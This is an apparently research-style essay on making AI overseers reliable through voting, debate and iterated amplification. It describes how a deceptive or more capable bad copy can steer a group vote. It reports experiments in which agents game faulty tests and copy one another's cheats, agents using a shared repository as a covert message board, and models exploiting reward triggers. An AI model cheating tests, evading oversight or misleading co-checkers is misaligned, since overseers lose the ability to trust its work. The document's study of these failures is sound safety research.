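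### From one approval to unanimity

The number of approvals required determines whether a group more often approves bad answers or rejects good ones. The table uses the approval rates from the password task, 95.3% for a good answer and 18.4% for a bad one, and assumes that six checkers decide independently.

| Approvals required | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 70% | practically 0% |
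| 2 of 6 | 31% | 0.0001% |
| 3 of 6 | 8.0% | 0.007% |
| 4 of 6 | 1.3% | 0.19% |
| 5 of 6 | 0.11% | 2.9% |
| 6 of 6 | 0.004% | 25% |

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, choose the threshold by adding up the expected losses from both mistakes:

loss = P(reject a good answer) + κ × P(accept a bad answer).

The weight κ is the number of bad answers per good answer, multiplied by how many times worse it is to accept a bad answer than to reject a good one. If 1% of answers are bad and the two mistakes are equally serious, κ is about 0.01, and the best threshold in the table is three approvals. If accepting a bad answer is a thousand times worse, κ is about 10 and the best threshold is five. Unanimity is still too strict, because it rejects a quarter of the good answers. If the group can generate a new answer after a rejection,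 rejecting a good answer only means another attempt, which favours a higher threshold.

The calculation changes if the checkers' errors are correlated. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models that checked factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. They used half the items to estimate each model's approval rates and the correlations between models, and the other half to test the thresholds they chose.

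| How the threshold was chosen | Average loss (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Majority | 60.3 |
| Minimum expected loss, assuming independent errors | 52.5 |
| Minimum expected loss, with measured correlations | 50.8 |

Most of the improvement came from accounting for how serious each of the two mistakes was. Adding the correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but reduced the loss much less. No threshold could make up for a lack of variety among the checkers. When the three votes came from repeated runs of one model, a majority vote was barely better than a single run.

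### When unanimous approval is weak evidence

With independent checkers, each extra approval raises the probability that an answer is good. Li and Hai proved that when errors are more strongly correlated on bad answers than on good ones, extra approvals past a certain point can lower that probability. The best rule for accepting answers may therefore have an upper limit on the number of approvals as well as a lower one.

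Unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that an answer is good than a split vote. Suppose half of all answers are good, and each of nine checkers independently approves a good answer 80% of the time. Nine in ten bad answers are obviously flawed, and each checker approves these only 10% of the time. The rest are deceptive, and each checker approves them 98% of the time. An answer with exactly seven approvals is then good 99.6% of the time, compared with 95% for eight approvals and 62% for nine. All nine checkers approve a good answer only 13% of the time, because at least one usually objects, but they all approve a deceptive answer 83% of the time.

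The effect depends on the kind of mistakes the checkers make, so unanimous approval isn't always suspicious. In Li and Hai's data, the average correlation between models from different families was nearly the same on good items (0.58) as on bad ones (0.60), measured on the scale of their model's hidden scores, although individual pairs could differ. Their benchmarks consisted mostly of ordinary errors and common misconceptions. An answer written to persuade the checkers would be closer to the deceptive answers in the example.

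## What can one bad copy do if the copies talk before they vote?

A copy that judges answers alone can do harm only through its own vote. Christiano's three copies talk before they vote, so a bad copy can also influence the others' votes. Talking can help good copies settle on a shared answer, but it also lets one copy's mistake spread to the rest. Discussion can therefore break the independence that the voting formulas assume, even when every copy is honest.

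### Balanced abilities

Christiano's scheme needs copies of roughly balanced ability, and he thinks any such scheme probably does. The probability that at least one of the three copies is bad is about 3ε. Even if the two good copies recognise the bad copy's proposal as bad and reject it, the bad copy can still decide which of the two good proposals wins. Each good proposal has two marks, one from each good copy, so a third mark from the bad copy settles the vote.

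A bad copy that chooses between the two good copies' proposals does little harm if those proposals are seldom flawed. Let h be the probability that a good copy's proposal has a serious flaw that neither good copy can see. A random choice between the two proposals is flawed with probability h. A bad copy that can see the flaws picks a flawed proposal whenever there is one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − h)<sup>2</sup>, or nearly 2h. If h and ε are both 1%, this raises the group's failure rate from 1% to about 1.03%, while a single copy fails about 2% of the time. If the bad copy is no cleverer than the others, the good copies can also counteract it by choosing the better proposal themselves.

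Christiano is more worried about a bad member that is far more capable than the rest. He imagines an overseer that is a friendly person with probability 1 − ε and a malicious superintelligence with probability ε. A group may then consist of two people and the superintelligence. In the network-security example, one person might propose locking the employee's account and the other a forced password change. The superintelligence knows that an intruder controls the password service, which neither person could discover. It points out, truthfully, that locking the account would interrupt the employee's work, and votes for the password change. The password change wins and the intruder gets the new password, even though both people acted sensibly.

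Such a system can also use the discussion to influence what the people propose, so h no longer limits the damage. If this works more than a third of the time, the group becomes less reliable than a single copy. The same threshold applies to a bad proposal that wins the vote outright.

Copies of one model are usually about equally capable, since a copy that fails by chance is no cleverer than the others. Different models may share fewer errors, but their abilities may also be less evenly matched. If the strongest member of a mixed panel is the bad one, the others may be unable to find the flaws in its arguments.

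### Agreement with and without a trusted vote counter

The number of bad members a group of equals can tolerate depends on how its members communicate. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around a city who must agree by messenger whether to attack. Some are traitors, who may send different messages to different generals. When a commander sends an order to the lieutenants, all the loyal lieutenants must follow the same order. If the commander is loyal, that must be the order the commander sent.

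Three generals can't guarantee this if one is a traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the second says the commander told him to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders. The first lieutenant can't tell which, so he has to attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who received an order to retreat has to retreat. So if the commander is the traitor and sent both orders, the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

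With four generals, the three lieutenants can tell one another what they heard and follow the majority. Tolerating b traitors takes at least 3b + 1 generals, so more than two-thirds must be loyal. In Lamport and colleagues' method, the number of messages grows quickly, from 9 for four generals and one traitor to 156 for seven generals and two traitors and 3,609 for ten generals and three traitors.

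If an overseer's copies all send their votes to one program that counts correctly, a bad copy can't report different votes to different members. The group then needs fewer good copies, and 2b + 1 copies in total are enough to tolerate b bad ones. Yin, Martin and colleagues (2003) used this difference to make reliable servers cheaper in *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services*. In their design, 3f + 1 machines agree on the order of incoming requests and tolerate f faulty ones. Once the order is fixed, only 2g + 1 machines have to carry out the requests to tolerate g faulty ones.

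The table shows the smallest groups that tolerate one or two bad copies, and how often such a group would contain more bad copies than it tolerates if each copy is independently bad 1% of the time.

| How the copies decide | Copies needed to tolerate one bad copy | Chance of more than one | Copies needed to tolerate two | Chance of more than two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted vote counter | 3 | 0.03% | 5 | 0.001% |
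| Unsigned messages to one another | 4 | 0.06% | 7 | 0.003% |

Both rules assume that the number of bad members has a known limit and that good members follow the procedure exactly. A majority vote also works only if the good members give matching answers. The result for unsigned messages assumes that every message sent arrives, and that the recipient knows who sent it and can detect a missing one.

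If the generals can also sign their messages with signatures nobody can forge, a commander who sends conflicting orders leaves proof of it. The loyal generals can then agree no matter how many traitors there are. But they could agree on a bad answer, so a majority vote still works only if most of the voters are good. Signatures also don't remove the two-thirds requirement when messages can be delayed without limit, which is why Yin and colleagues need 3f + 1 machines to agree on the order.

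If a program posts every message where all the copies can read it, a bad copy can't tell one copy that a plan is safe and another that it is dangerous. It can still mislead them all with the same message.

Language models often fail to agree even when nobody is trying to stop them. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4 to 16 small models could settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. The models had no reason to prefer one number to another, but only 41.6% of 600 runs without a bad agent ended in valid agreement. Larger groups did worse. Merely warning the better of the two models tested that bad agents might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. When bad agents actually joined a group of eight good ones, the group usually failed to agree before the deadline, but it rarely agreed on a wrong value.

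Discarding extreme proposals can help the good agents agree. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 good agents and some bad ones that tried to prevent agreement. In each round, a program discarded the highest and lowest proposals, as many at each end as there were bad agents. In one set of ten runs with two bad agents, this filter raised the share that ended in agreement from 10% to 100%. It still worked when the program overestimated the number of bad agents. But the bad agents proposed extreme values, and Anand and Pappas note that cleverer ones could stay within the range of the honest proposals. The filter is also hard to apply to written plans, which have no obvious highest and lowest values.

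### What discussion adds to a vote

Agreement is useful only if it tends to be on the right answer. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debate with an immediate vote on first answers, to separate the effect of discussion from that of voting. They gave seven sets of questions to groups of five language models. In a debate, each model answered alone, then read other models' answers and revised its own for two, three or five rounds, and the group then usually took a vote. They tried debates in which each model saw all the others' answers, each saw only some, or a central model combined them.

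| Model | Average accuracy of one model | Best debate | Immediate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Debate did better than the vote on some sets of questions, but the vote had the higher average for both models. The largest loss from debate was in arithmetic, where Qwen's accuracy fell from 99% with an immediate vote to 67% after three rounds in which every model saw all the answers. That was lower than the accuracy of a single model.

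Choi and colleagues explain the result by giving each agent a numerical weight for every possible answer. The agent picks an answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight, then adds one to an answer's weight each time it sees an agent give it. Suppose an agent gives the right answer a weight of 9.9 and the wrong one 0.1, so it is right 99% of the time. If it sees five answers from agents like itself, counting its own, 4.95 of them will be right on average. Its expected probability of being right is then (9.9 + 4.95)/15, which is still 99%. Choi and colleagues prove that if the average belief of an agent's neighbours equals its own, its belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that the expected next value equals the present value.

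Such a discussion makes the group's vote worse, even though it doesn't make the average copy worse. If one copy gives a wrong answer, all five become more likely to repeat it. The table applies the model to a question with two possible answers. In the last two rows, one of the five copies is bad and always argues and votes for the wrong answer.

| Group of five | Before discussion | After one round |
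|---|---|---|
| Error rate of a good copy, no bad copy present | 1% | 1% |
| Failure rate of the vote, no bad copy present | 0.001% | 0.02% |
| Error rate of a good copy, one bad copy present | 1% | 7.6% |
| Failure rate of the vote, one bad copy present | 0.06% | 3.2% |

One bad copy makes the vote about 50 times more likely to fail if it can talk to the others first than if it can only vote. The size of the effect depends on how easily the copies change their answers. With ten times the starting weights, each answer they saw would influence them much less.

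The model's agents count answers without judging the reasons behind them, which leaves out the main reason for having a discussion. If copies can recognise a correct argument, right answers should spread more easily than wrong ones. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this model with one by Hu and colleagues, who prove that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions.

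Choi and colleagues tested how much such an advantage could help by making Qwen agents keep any right answer they reached. Average accuracy after five rounds rose from 71% to 83%, well above that of the immediate vote. In practice, this would require already knowing the answers. When agents instead kept an answer that matched the previous round's majority, accuracy after two rounds was 76.3%, just below that of the immediate vote.

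A larger comparison also found little benefit from debate. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 small models on mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. Three copies that debated for three rounds were right 84.4% of the time on average. A vote on nine separate answers, which took the same number of replies, was right 84.8% of the time and used less than a third of the tokens.

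Debate corrected some mistakes that an immediate vote could not. Groups of different models overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities from the first round, compared with 42.9% for groups of identical models. Over all questions, though, mixed groups of three were about one percentage point less accurate than a vote on nine separate answers from the same models. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In one test, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the agents read one another's answers once, and further rounds added nothing.

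### When discussion helped

Discussion has worked better when each member had a specific job. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) gave a team of three different models 15 practice problems in mathematics. One member studied the team's conversations and suggested better ways to organise them, such as by assigning members to check particular claims. The researchers kept the most useful strategies. The team then ran all of these, unchanged, on each new problem, and one member chose among the solutions.

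| Method | Average accuracy on five sets of mathematics and physics problems |
|---|---|
| Vote among the three members | 47.3% |
| Best single member | 48.8% |
| Ordinary debate | 52.7% |
| Best member carrying out all the roles, at about the same total cost | 58.7% |
| Perfect choice among the members' separate answers | 59.0% |
| Team with learned strategies | 66.7% |

No method of choosing among the three separate answers could exceed 59.0%, so the team must have found some solutions through discussion. On one competition problem, all three members first gave wrong answers. One had the right method but had made a counting error, another corrected the count, and the third checked the correction.

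Pappu and colleagues also trained a second team for science, general knowledge and logic questions. It produced at least one right solution for 87.9% of the questions but chose a right one for only 72.8%, barely better than the 72.1% for one model carrying out all the roles. To find out why the benefit varied, the researchers showed ten other models pairs of right and wrong solutions from the teams. The easier it was for these judges to pick the right solution, the more a team tended to improve on its best member, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight sets of questions.

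Discussion should therefore help an overseer most on questions where a correct argument is easy to recognise once somebody has made it, which is also where a bad copy would find it hardest to persuade the others with a false one. The experiment included no members trying to mislead the others, so it doesn't show how well the strategies would resist them.

### How cheating spread between agents

A bad copy may also persuade others by example alone. Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could report the fault, submit a correct program that failed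 the test, or cheat by making its program return the wrong answer the test expected.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams, agents could read code that teammates had submitted in the previous round and see whether the system had accepted it. If that code included an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% if it was all honest work.

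Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat too. Vaid suggests that agents copy an accepted cheat partly because it was allowed and partly because it shows them how to cheat. Even a rejected cheat shows other agents a way to pass the test.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a teammate warned them in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed a cheat without a label, and 82% cheated when the cheat was labelled "accepted". In another experiment with unlabelled cheats, one cheating teammate led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2.

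Vaid also placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When the networks moved on to a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

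The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

These agents were completing tasks with a strong temptation to cheat, not judging one another's proposals, but the results still matter for voting because they show that one bad member can make others bad. Suppose a group of three contains one bad copy, and each good copy follows it with probability f, independently of the other. The bad side gets a majority if at least one good copy follows, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − f)<sup>2</sup>. The group's failure rate is then about 3ε(1 − (1 − f)<sup>2</sup>), so talking makes the group less reliable than a single copy if f is above about 18%. At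 34%, the rate at which agents cheated after seeing the reviewed cheats, the group would fail 1.7 times as often as one copy.

Unwanted behaviour also seems to have spread outside planned experiments. Before the Hugging Face hack, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests used a shared software repository as an unauthorised message board. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, bad behaviour seems to have spread through these messages. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much of their bad behaviour the messages caused.

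### Limiting what one copy can influence

The simplest protection is to make every copy write down its answer before it reads any other copy's. A program can then compare these independent votes with the votes after the discussion. If the majority has changed, the program could ask new copies that haven't seen the discussion. Limiting the discussion to one exchange would keep most of the benefit that Ferreira and colleagues found while giving a bad copy fewer chances to persuade the others.

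The program can also limit what the copies read. In *Hear Both Sides* (2026), agents passed on only messages chosen to preserve different points of view. This method was more accurate than a majority vote in eight of twelve comparisons. Whatever selects the messages would have to be reliable, since it could otherwise hide every objection.

A secret ballot prevents copies from following the majority. In the example instructions in *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), each model receives a numbered list of solutions and replies only with the number of its choice, without seeing how the others voted. An earlier step removes explanations and statements of agreement from the solutions. This takes away a bad copy's arguments, but also any good reasons that would help voters recognise the right answer.

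Vaid's results suggest that hiding verdicts is not enough if copies can guess them. Without labels on the accepted cheats, 74 of 84 agents still copied them, down from 81, because the instructions said that code would be accepted if it passed the tests. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents post warnings before that decision.

Designers can also separate the copies that propose answers from those that judge them. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes a system in which some agents write answers in parallel and others score them independently. The system then combines the scores with a method designed to withstand malicious agents. No single agent leads the group, so it doesn't have to start again each time a leader turns out to be bad. The team of models in Pappu and colleagues' study used a similar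 separation in one of its strategies. DeepSeek-V3 often had useful ideas but also made mistakes, so it could suggest solutions while the other two members checked the disputed steps without it.

The same principle suggests using a critic that can speak but not vote. Suppose three copies vote on a yes-or-no question after reading comments from a fourth, and the voters can't talk to one another. A bad critic has to mislead two of the three voters, while a bad member of an ordinary group needs to mislead only one of the other two. Also, only one copy can mislead the others, instead of three. If a bad critic misleads each voter independently with probability f, it causes failures at a rate of ε(3f<sup>2</sup> − 2f<sup>3</sup>). A bad voter can't persuade anyone, so it matters only if another voter also fails, which is rare enough to ignore here.

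| Chance that a bad copy misleads each listener (f) | Three copies that talk and vote | Three silent voters and one critic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.57ε | 0.03ε |
| 20% | 1.08ε | 0.10ε |
| 34% | 1.69ε | 0.27ε |
| 94% | 2.99ε | 0.99ε |

The fourth copy increases the number of consultations by a third, but at a persuasion rate of 20% it makes the group about ten times more reliable. If the critic is far cleverer than the voters and can persuade them nearly every time, the group fails about as often as a single copy, because its reliability then depends on the critic's error rate.

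## Can reliability keep pace over repeated rounds of amplification and training?

Christiano's plan repeats amplification and distillation many times, so voting has to keep working as the overseer changes. Each round of amplification makes the overseer more capable but less reliable. Voting then makes it more reliable but somewhat less capable. The plan succeeds only if each full cycle leaves the overseer more capable and more reliable than before.

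### One round of the loop

Suppose amplification uses ten consultations per answer, which multiplies a small error rate by about ten. A majority of three turns ε into about 3ε<sup>2</sup> if failures are independent. Assume also that distillation reproduces the combined system perfectly. If the copies vote first and the amplified system then uses the winning answers, a full round turns ε into

10 × 3ε<sup>2</sup> = 30ε<sup>2</sup>.

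This is lower than ε only if ε is below 1/30, or about 3.3%. With the exact formulas, the threshold is slightly higher, at about 3.5%. An overseer that starts with a 4% error rate fails 4.6% of the time after one round and 77% of the time by the fifth. If the first amplification comes before the first vote, the starting error rate must be below about 1/300, because it rises tenfold before any vote can reduce it.

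A vote that cuts errors only by a constant factor may not keep up with amplification, however reliable the overseer is at the start. In Christiano's approval vote, if a single bad copy's proposal wins 10% of the time, the vote reduces an error rate of ε to about 0.3ε. Amplification then raises it to about 3ε, so the error rate roughly triples every round. The table shows this for an overseer with an initial error rate of 1%.

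| Vote in each round | Error rate after one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| Three copies, a lone bad proposal never wins | 0.30% | 0.027% | 0.0002% |
| Three copies, it wins 1% of the time | 0.59% | 0.28% | 0.11% |
| Three copies, it wins 10% of the time | 3.2% | 11% | 48% |
| Nine copies in two levels, it wins 10% of the time at each | 0.99% | 0.98% | 0.97% |

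Three copies break even only if a lone bad proposal wins no more than about one time in 30. Each good copy must then reject bad proposals at least 95% of the time, by the earlier formula for approval voting, whereas 59% was enough for a single vote without amplification.

### Making up for lost capability

These figures leave out the capability lost in each vote. Christiano argued that the loop is almost guaranteed to work if voting reduces errors faster than linearly, as a reduction from ε to 3ε<sup>2</sup> does, while amplification increases them only by a constant factor. Some number of amplifications, N, that doesn't depend on ε will more than restore the capability lost in one vote. Together, these N amplifications multiply errors by a fixed amount, while the factor by which a vote reduces errors grows without limit as ε shrinks.

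For example, if three amplifications more than make up for one vote, they multiply errors by 1,000. The full cycle turns ε into 3,000ε<sup>2</sup>, so reliability improves if ε starts below one in 3,000. If it takes six amplifications, ε must start below one in three million. In theory, some starting error rate is always low enough, but it may not be possible to build an overseer that reliable.

For votes that cut errors only by a constant factor, Christiano gave a separate condition:

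Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

A vote divides the error rate by R and reduces capability by Δ. Capability amplification multiplies the error rate by R′ and increases capability by Δ′. Each side is therefore an amount of capability per unit of reliability, with reliability measured on a logarithmic scale because its changes multiply.

Suppose a designer runs m amplifications and n votes. Capability rises overall if mΔ′ > nΔ, which means m/n > Δ/Δ′. The error rate falls overall if R<sup>n</sup> > R′<sup>m</sup>, which means m/n < log R/log R′. Some ratio of amplifications to votes meets both requirements exactly when Δ/Δ′ < log R/log R′, which is equivalent to Christiano's condition.

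If a vote reduces the error rate from ε to 0.3ε and an amplification multiplies it by ten, then log R is 0.52 and log R′ is 1 in base 10. Each amplification must therefore add at least 1.9 times as much capability as a vote removes. If it adds three times as much, two votes per amplification leave the overseer more capable and its error rate about 10% lower. If it adds only 1.5 times as much, no mixture of votes and amplifications can increase capability without also increasing the error rate.

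Christiano considered the condition plausible but far from certain. He also required the procedure to be efficient enough to supply rewards for semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the overseer evaluates only some of the learner's actions. Each nested vote triples the number of consultations, so a mixture that satisfies the inequality may still require too many.

The condition also treats capability as a single quantity that amplification can replace, which may not hold if voting removes a particular skill, such as one textbook writer's sense of what a beginner will understand. Adding more copies that have to communicate in the same way might never bring that skill back. Voting also doesn't create new abilities, as *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves for repeated checks on a fixed answer. A majority of N independent checks has an error rate of at most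 e<sup>−N/18</sup>, but it accepts the same set of answers as a single reliable check.

### Errors that each round adds

Christiano noted that the reliability of the human and of the learning method limits how reliable the overseer can become. A vote at the start of a round reduces errors left over from earlier rounds, but it can't remove mistakes that the human makes while combining the answers or that training introduces afterwards. If these new errors occur at a combined rate a, then a full round changes the error rate from ε to about 30ε<sup>2</sup> + a.

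| New errors per round (a) | Error rate the loop settles at | Starting error rate must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 3.2% |
| 0.5% | 0.61% | 2.7% |
| More than 0.83% | does not settle at a low rate | no starting rate works |

The 0.83% limit is almost the same as the limit for trees in which each copy has its own subtree, because the two calculations are nearly identical. A final vote among copies of the finished model could reduce chance failures below the level in the table, but the model would then have to run several times for each question.

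*Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) derives a similar limit for a model that repeatedly revises its own answers. If each revision corrects a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones, accuracy approaches f/(f + b), whatever its starting value. If each revision corrects half of the wrong answers and spoils 1% of the right ones, accuracy approaches 98%, so it would rise for a model that started at 90% but fall for one that started at 99%. To keep the error rate at one in a million, a revision that corrects half of the wrong answers could spoil only about one right answer in two million.

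Training can also turn chance failures into shared ones. Suppose the overseer happens to answer one training question wrongly. If the new model memorises that answer, every copy will repeat the mistake, and the next round's vote won't catch it. *Augur* (2026) proves that when several judges learn from one teacher's answers, the benefit of voting among them disappears as they imitate the teacher more closely. In one of its experiments, a measure of how closely the judges copied their teacher rose from 10% to 70% over successive rounds of training, without a corresponding change in accuracy.

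Filtering the training data leaves the same kind of error behind. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes a loop in which a model trains on whichever of its own answers a checker accepts. Suppose 10% of the answers are wrong, and the checker accepts every right answer but misses a fifth of the wrong ones. About 2.2% of the accepted answers are then wrong, and the checker can't detect any of them, so using it again in the next round would not remove them.

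### Why imitation passes failures on

Christiano considered reliability amplification necessary if the system learns by imitation, because even a perfect imitator fails as often as its overseer, and each round of capability amplification then raises the failure rate. Capability amplification that never lowered reliability would also solve the problem, but Christiano noted that it would be harder to design because it would have to increase capability and preserve reliability at once.

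A learner that imitates the overseer less faithfully may be more reliable. If the overseer answers a question correctly 99% of the time and the learner always gives its most probable answer, the learner can be right every time. This amounts to a plurality vote over its training examples, so it shares voting's weakness on open questions, where the most common answer may be a bad one.

### A reward that shifts by 0.01

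In reinforcement learning, the learner tries actions and learns to choose those that earn high rewards. Christiano argued that a learner trained only in this way already has a form of reliability amplification. If the overseer fails with probability 1%, its failures change the reward for any action by at most 0.01, so the learner should still avoid highly undesirable actions.

To see why, suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let r be the reward that a working overseer would give an action, and b the reward that a failed one would give. The average reward is

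(1 − ε)r + εb,

which differs from r by ε(b − r), and therefore by no more than ε. Suppose that helping a user deserves 0.9 and sabotage deserves 0. Even if failed overseers always reward sabotage and punish help, sabotage earns 0.01 on average and help earns 0.891. The failures can reverse the order of two actions only if their proper rewards differ by less than ε/(1 − ε), or about 0.0101.

Amplification also does less damage here. After one round without voting, the overseer fails 9.6% of the time, but the average reward is still at most 0.096 for sabotage and at least 0.81 for helping. A learner that chooses the action with the highest average reward will therefore help every time, whereas a perfect imitator would sabotage 9.6% of the time. This guarantee weakens as the rounds continue. If the overseer fails half the time, its failures can make sabotage score as well as any other action.

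The argument requires bounded rewards. If a failed overseer could give sabotage a reward of 1,000, a 1% chance of that failure would add 10 to sabotage's average reward, outweighing any ordinary reward. Capping rewards at 1 prevents this, but failures may still obscure small differences between good actions. An overseer that rates two plans 0.900 and 0.905 can't reliably distinguish them if its failures may shift each rating by 0.01. The learner would avoid sabotage but might choose the slightly worse plan.

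The 1% must also be the chance of failure for each action, not an average over all actions. Suppose a program accepts any argument containing a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in 1% of arguments. The program's average error rate may be no more than 1%, but a bad argument that contains the phrase gets the full reward every time. The error rate will approach 100% once a learner trained to maximize reward finds the phrase and keeps using it, whereas a learner trained to imitate good arguments isn't rewarded for finding it.

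*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves that, without any assumptions about how the observed reward can be wrong, no strategy can reduce the worst-case loss below half that of the worst possible strategy. In the paper's example, a robot finds a high reward in the shower that may be false. Baking cakes instead doesn't help unless the robot has some reason to think the reward for cakes is more trustworthy.

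### How noisy rewards affect language models

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) is the fullest test of the distinction between random and exploitable failures. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards for language models and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors a model can learn to trigger may stop progress or cause a collapse, sometimes even if they are rare at first.

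For a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, random errors shrink the difference between the two. If the checker accepts a share ρ<sup>+</sup> of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ<sup>−</sup> of right ones, the average difference is

J = 1 − ρ<sup>+</sup> − ρ<sup>−</sup>.

With both error rates at 1%, J is 0.98, so the learner gets nearly the full signal. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether such noise affects only how fast the learner improves or also the accuracy it finally reaches. Gupta and Joshi describe an analysis in which a positive J only slows learning, a J of zero prevents it, and a negative J makes the model worse.

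Some models tolerated far more than 1% noise. In one experiment from the review, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions. With all rewards correct, it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were reversed, although J was still 0.4, so a positive J does not guarantee that a real learner will succeed.

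Exploitable errors did much more damage. Egashira and colleagues altered a checker so that it accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after normal training. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. In another study, a language model judge gave too much credit for phrases that introduce reasoning. The model trained with that judge learned to exploit this, and 94% of its outputs were just "Thought Process:". An overseer with such a weakness needs security amplification or a different checker, because a vote among its copies would usually approve the same output.

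Other experiments replaced the right answers to some training questions with the model's own common mistakes. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that performance stayed close to normal in most settings when up to 30% of the answers were wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurable losses when 20–30% were wrong, and no safe threshold. Neither experiment fits the 0.01 argument closely, because a wrong answer key rewards the same mistake on every attempt, which makes the failure rate for that question 100% regardless of the average across questions.

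Rewarding a model for matching its own majority vote is risky because the model can earn the reward by making its attempts agree, whether or not they are right. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* rewarded models for giving the answer that most of their attempts gave. Rewards rose sharply, and then performance dropped.

Even an accurate reward doesn't guarantee a reliable learner, because training is never perfect and the remaining bad decisions add up across a large tree. Christiano accepted that a system trained purely by reinforcement learning might therefore still need reliability amplification.

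### The Farlamp project

Richard Möhn, an independent researcher in Japan, set out to test directly whether the loop needs an explicit fix. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes his plan to adapt Christiano and colleagues' toy-problem code to reinforcement learning, introduce overseer failures, and see how the overall failure rate changed. Farlamp stands for "failures in RL-based amplification". Christiano paid for the work.

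Möhn later decided to introduce failures first into the original version, which learns by imitation. He trained a tiny model on easy tasks, and it became more reliable than the amplified overseer that supplied its training answers. This shows that an imitator can fail less often than its overseer. The toy problems have definite right answers, so the model may have learned the most common answer and ignored the occasional failures.

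Möhn used small datasets and short training runs in the experiment to find mistakes quickly. Apart from that one encouraging finding, he wrote, his results either confirmed what he already understood about the code or were useless because of his own errors.

Möhn never reached the reinforcement learning experiments that were the aim of the project. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), he says that Christiano funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020, and that two other funds then rejected his applications. He also thought he had spent too little time learning the basics of machine learning before trying to produce results. His experiments therefore leave open whether explicit reliability amplification is necessary, especially when the overseer's failures are deliberate or good answers don't match each other.

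### Imitation and preferences under weak supervision

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) compared two ways of learning from an unreliable supervisor in a larger experiment. Small language models supervised larger ones on school mathematics, database queries and safe responses to instructions. The supervisor first wrote example answers for the larger model to imitate. It then compared pairs of the larger model's answers, and a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the larger model to produce the preferred kind.

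In all four combinations of task and model size, the larger model became more accurate than the supervisor it was trained to imitate, though it remained well below the accuracy of the same model trained on correct answers. Part of the improvement probably came from the larger model's earlier training.

DPO then improved the model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. It did improve the model when Ye and colleagues replaced the small supervisor's comparisons with perfect ones. They suggest that with unreliable comparisons, DPO overfits to the supervisor's mistakes unless a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. But a penalty strong enough to prevent overfitting also stops the model from unlearning the errors it picked up by imitation.

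Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to correct the training examples:

1. Split the examples into two halves and train one model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers for the half it did not see.
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace an answer if the supervisor prefers the new one, up to 15% of the examples per round.
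5. Train a new model from the beginning on the updated examples, and repeat.

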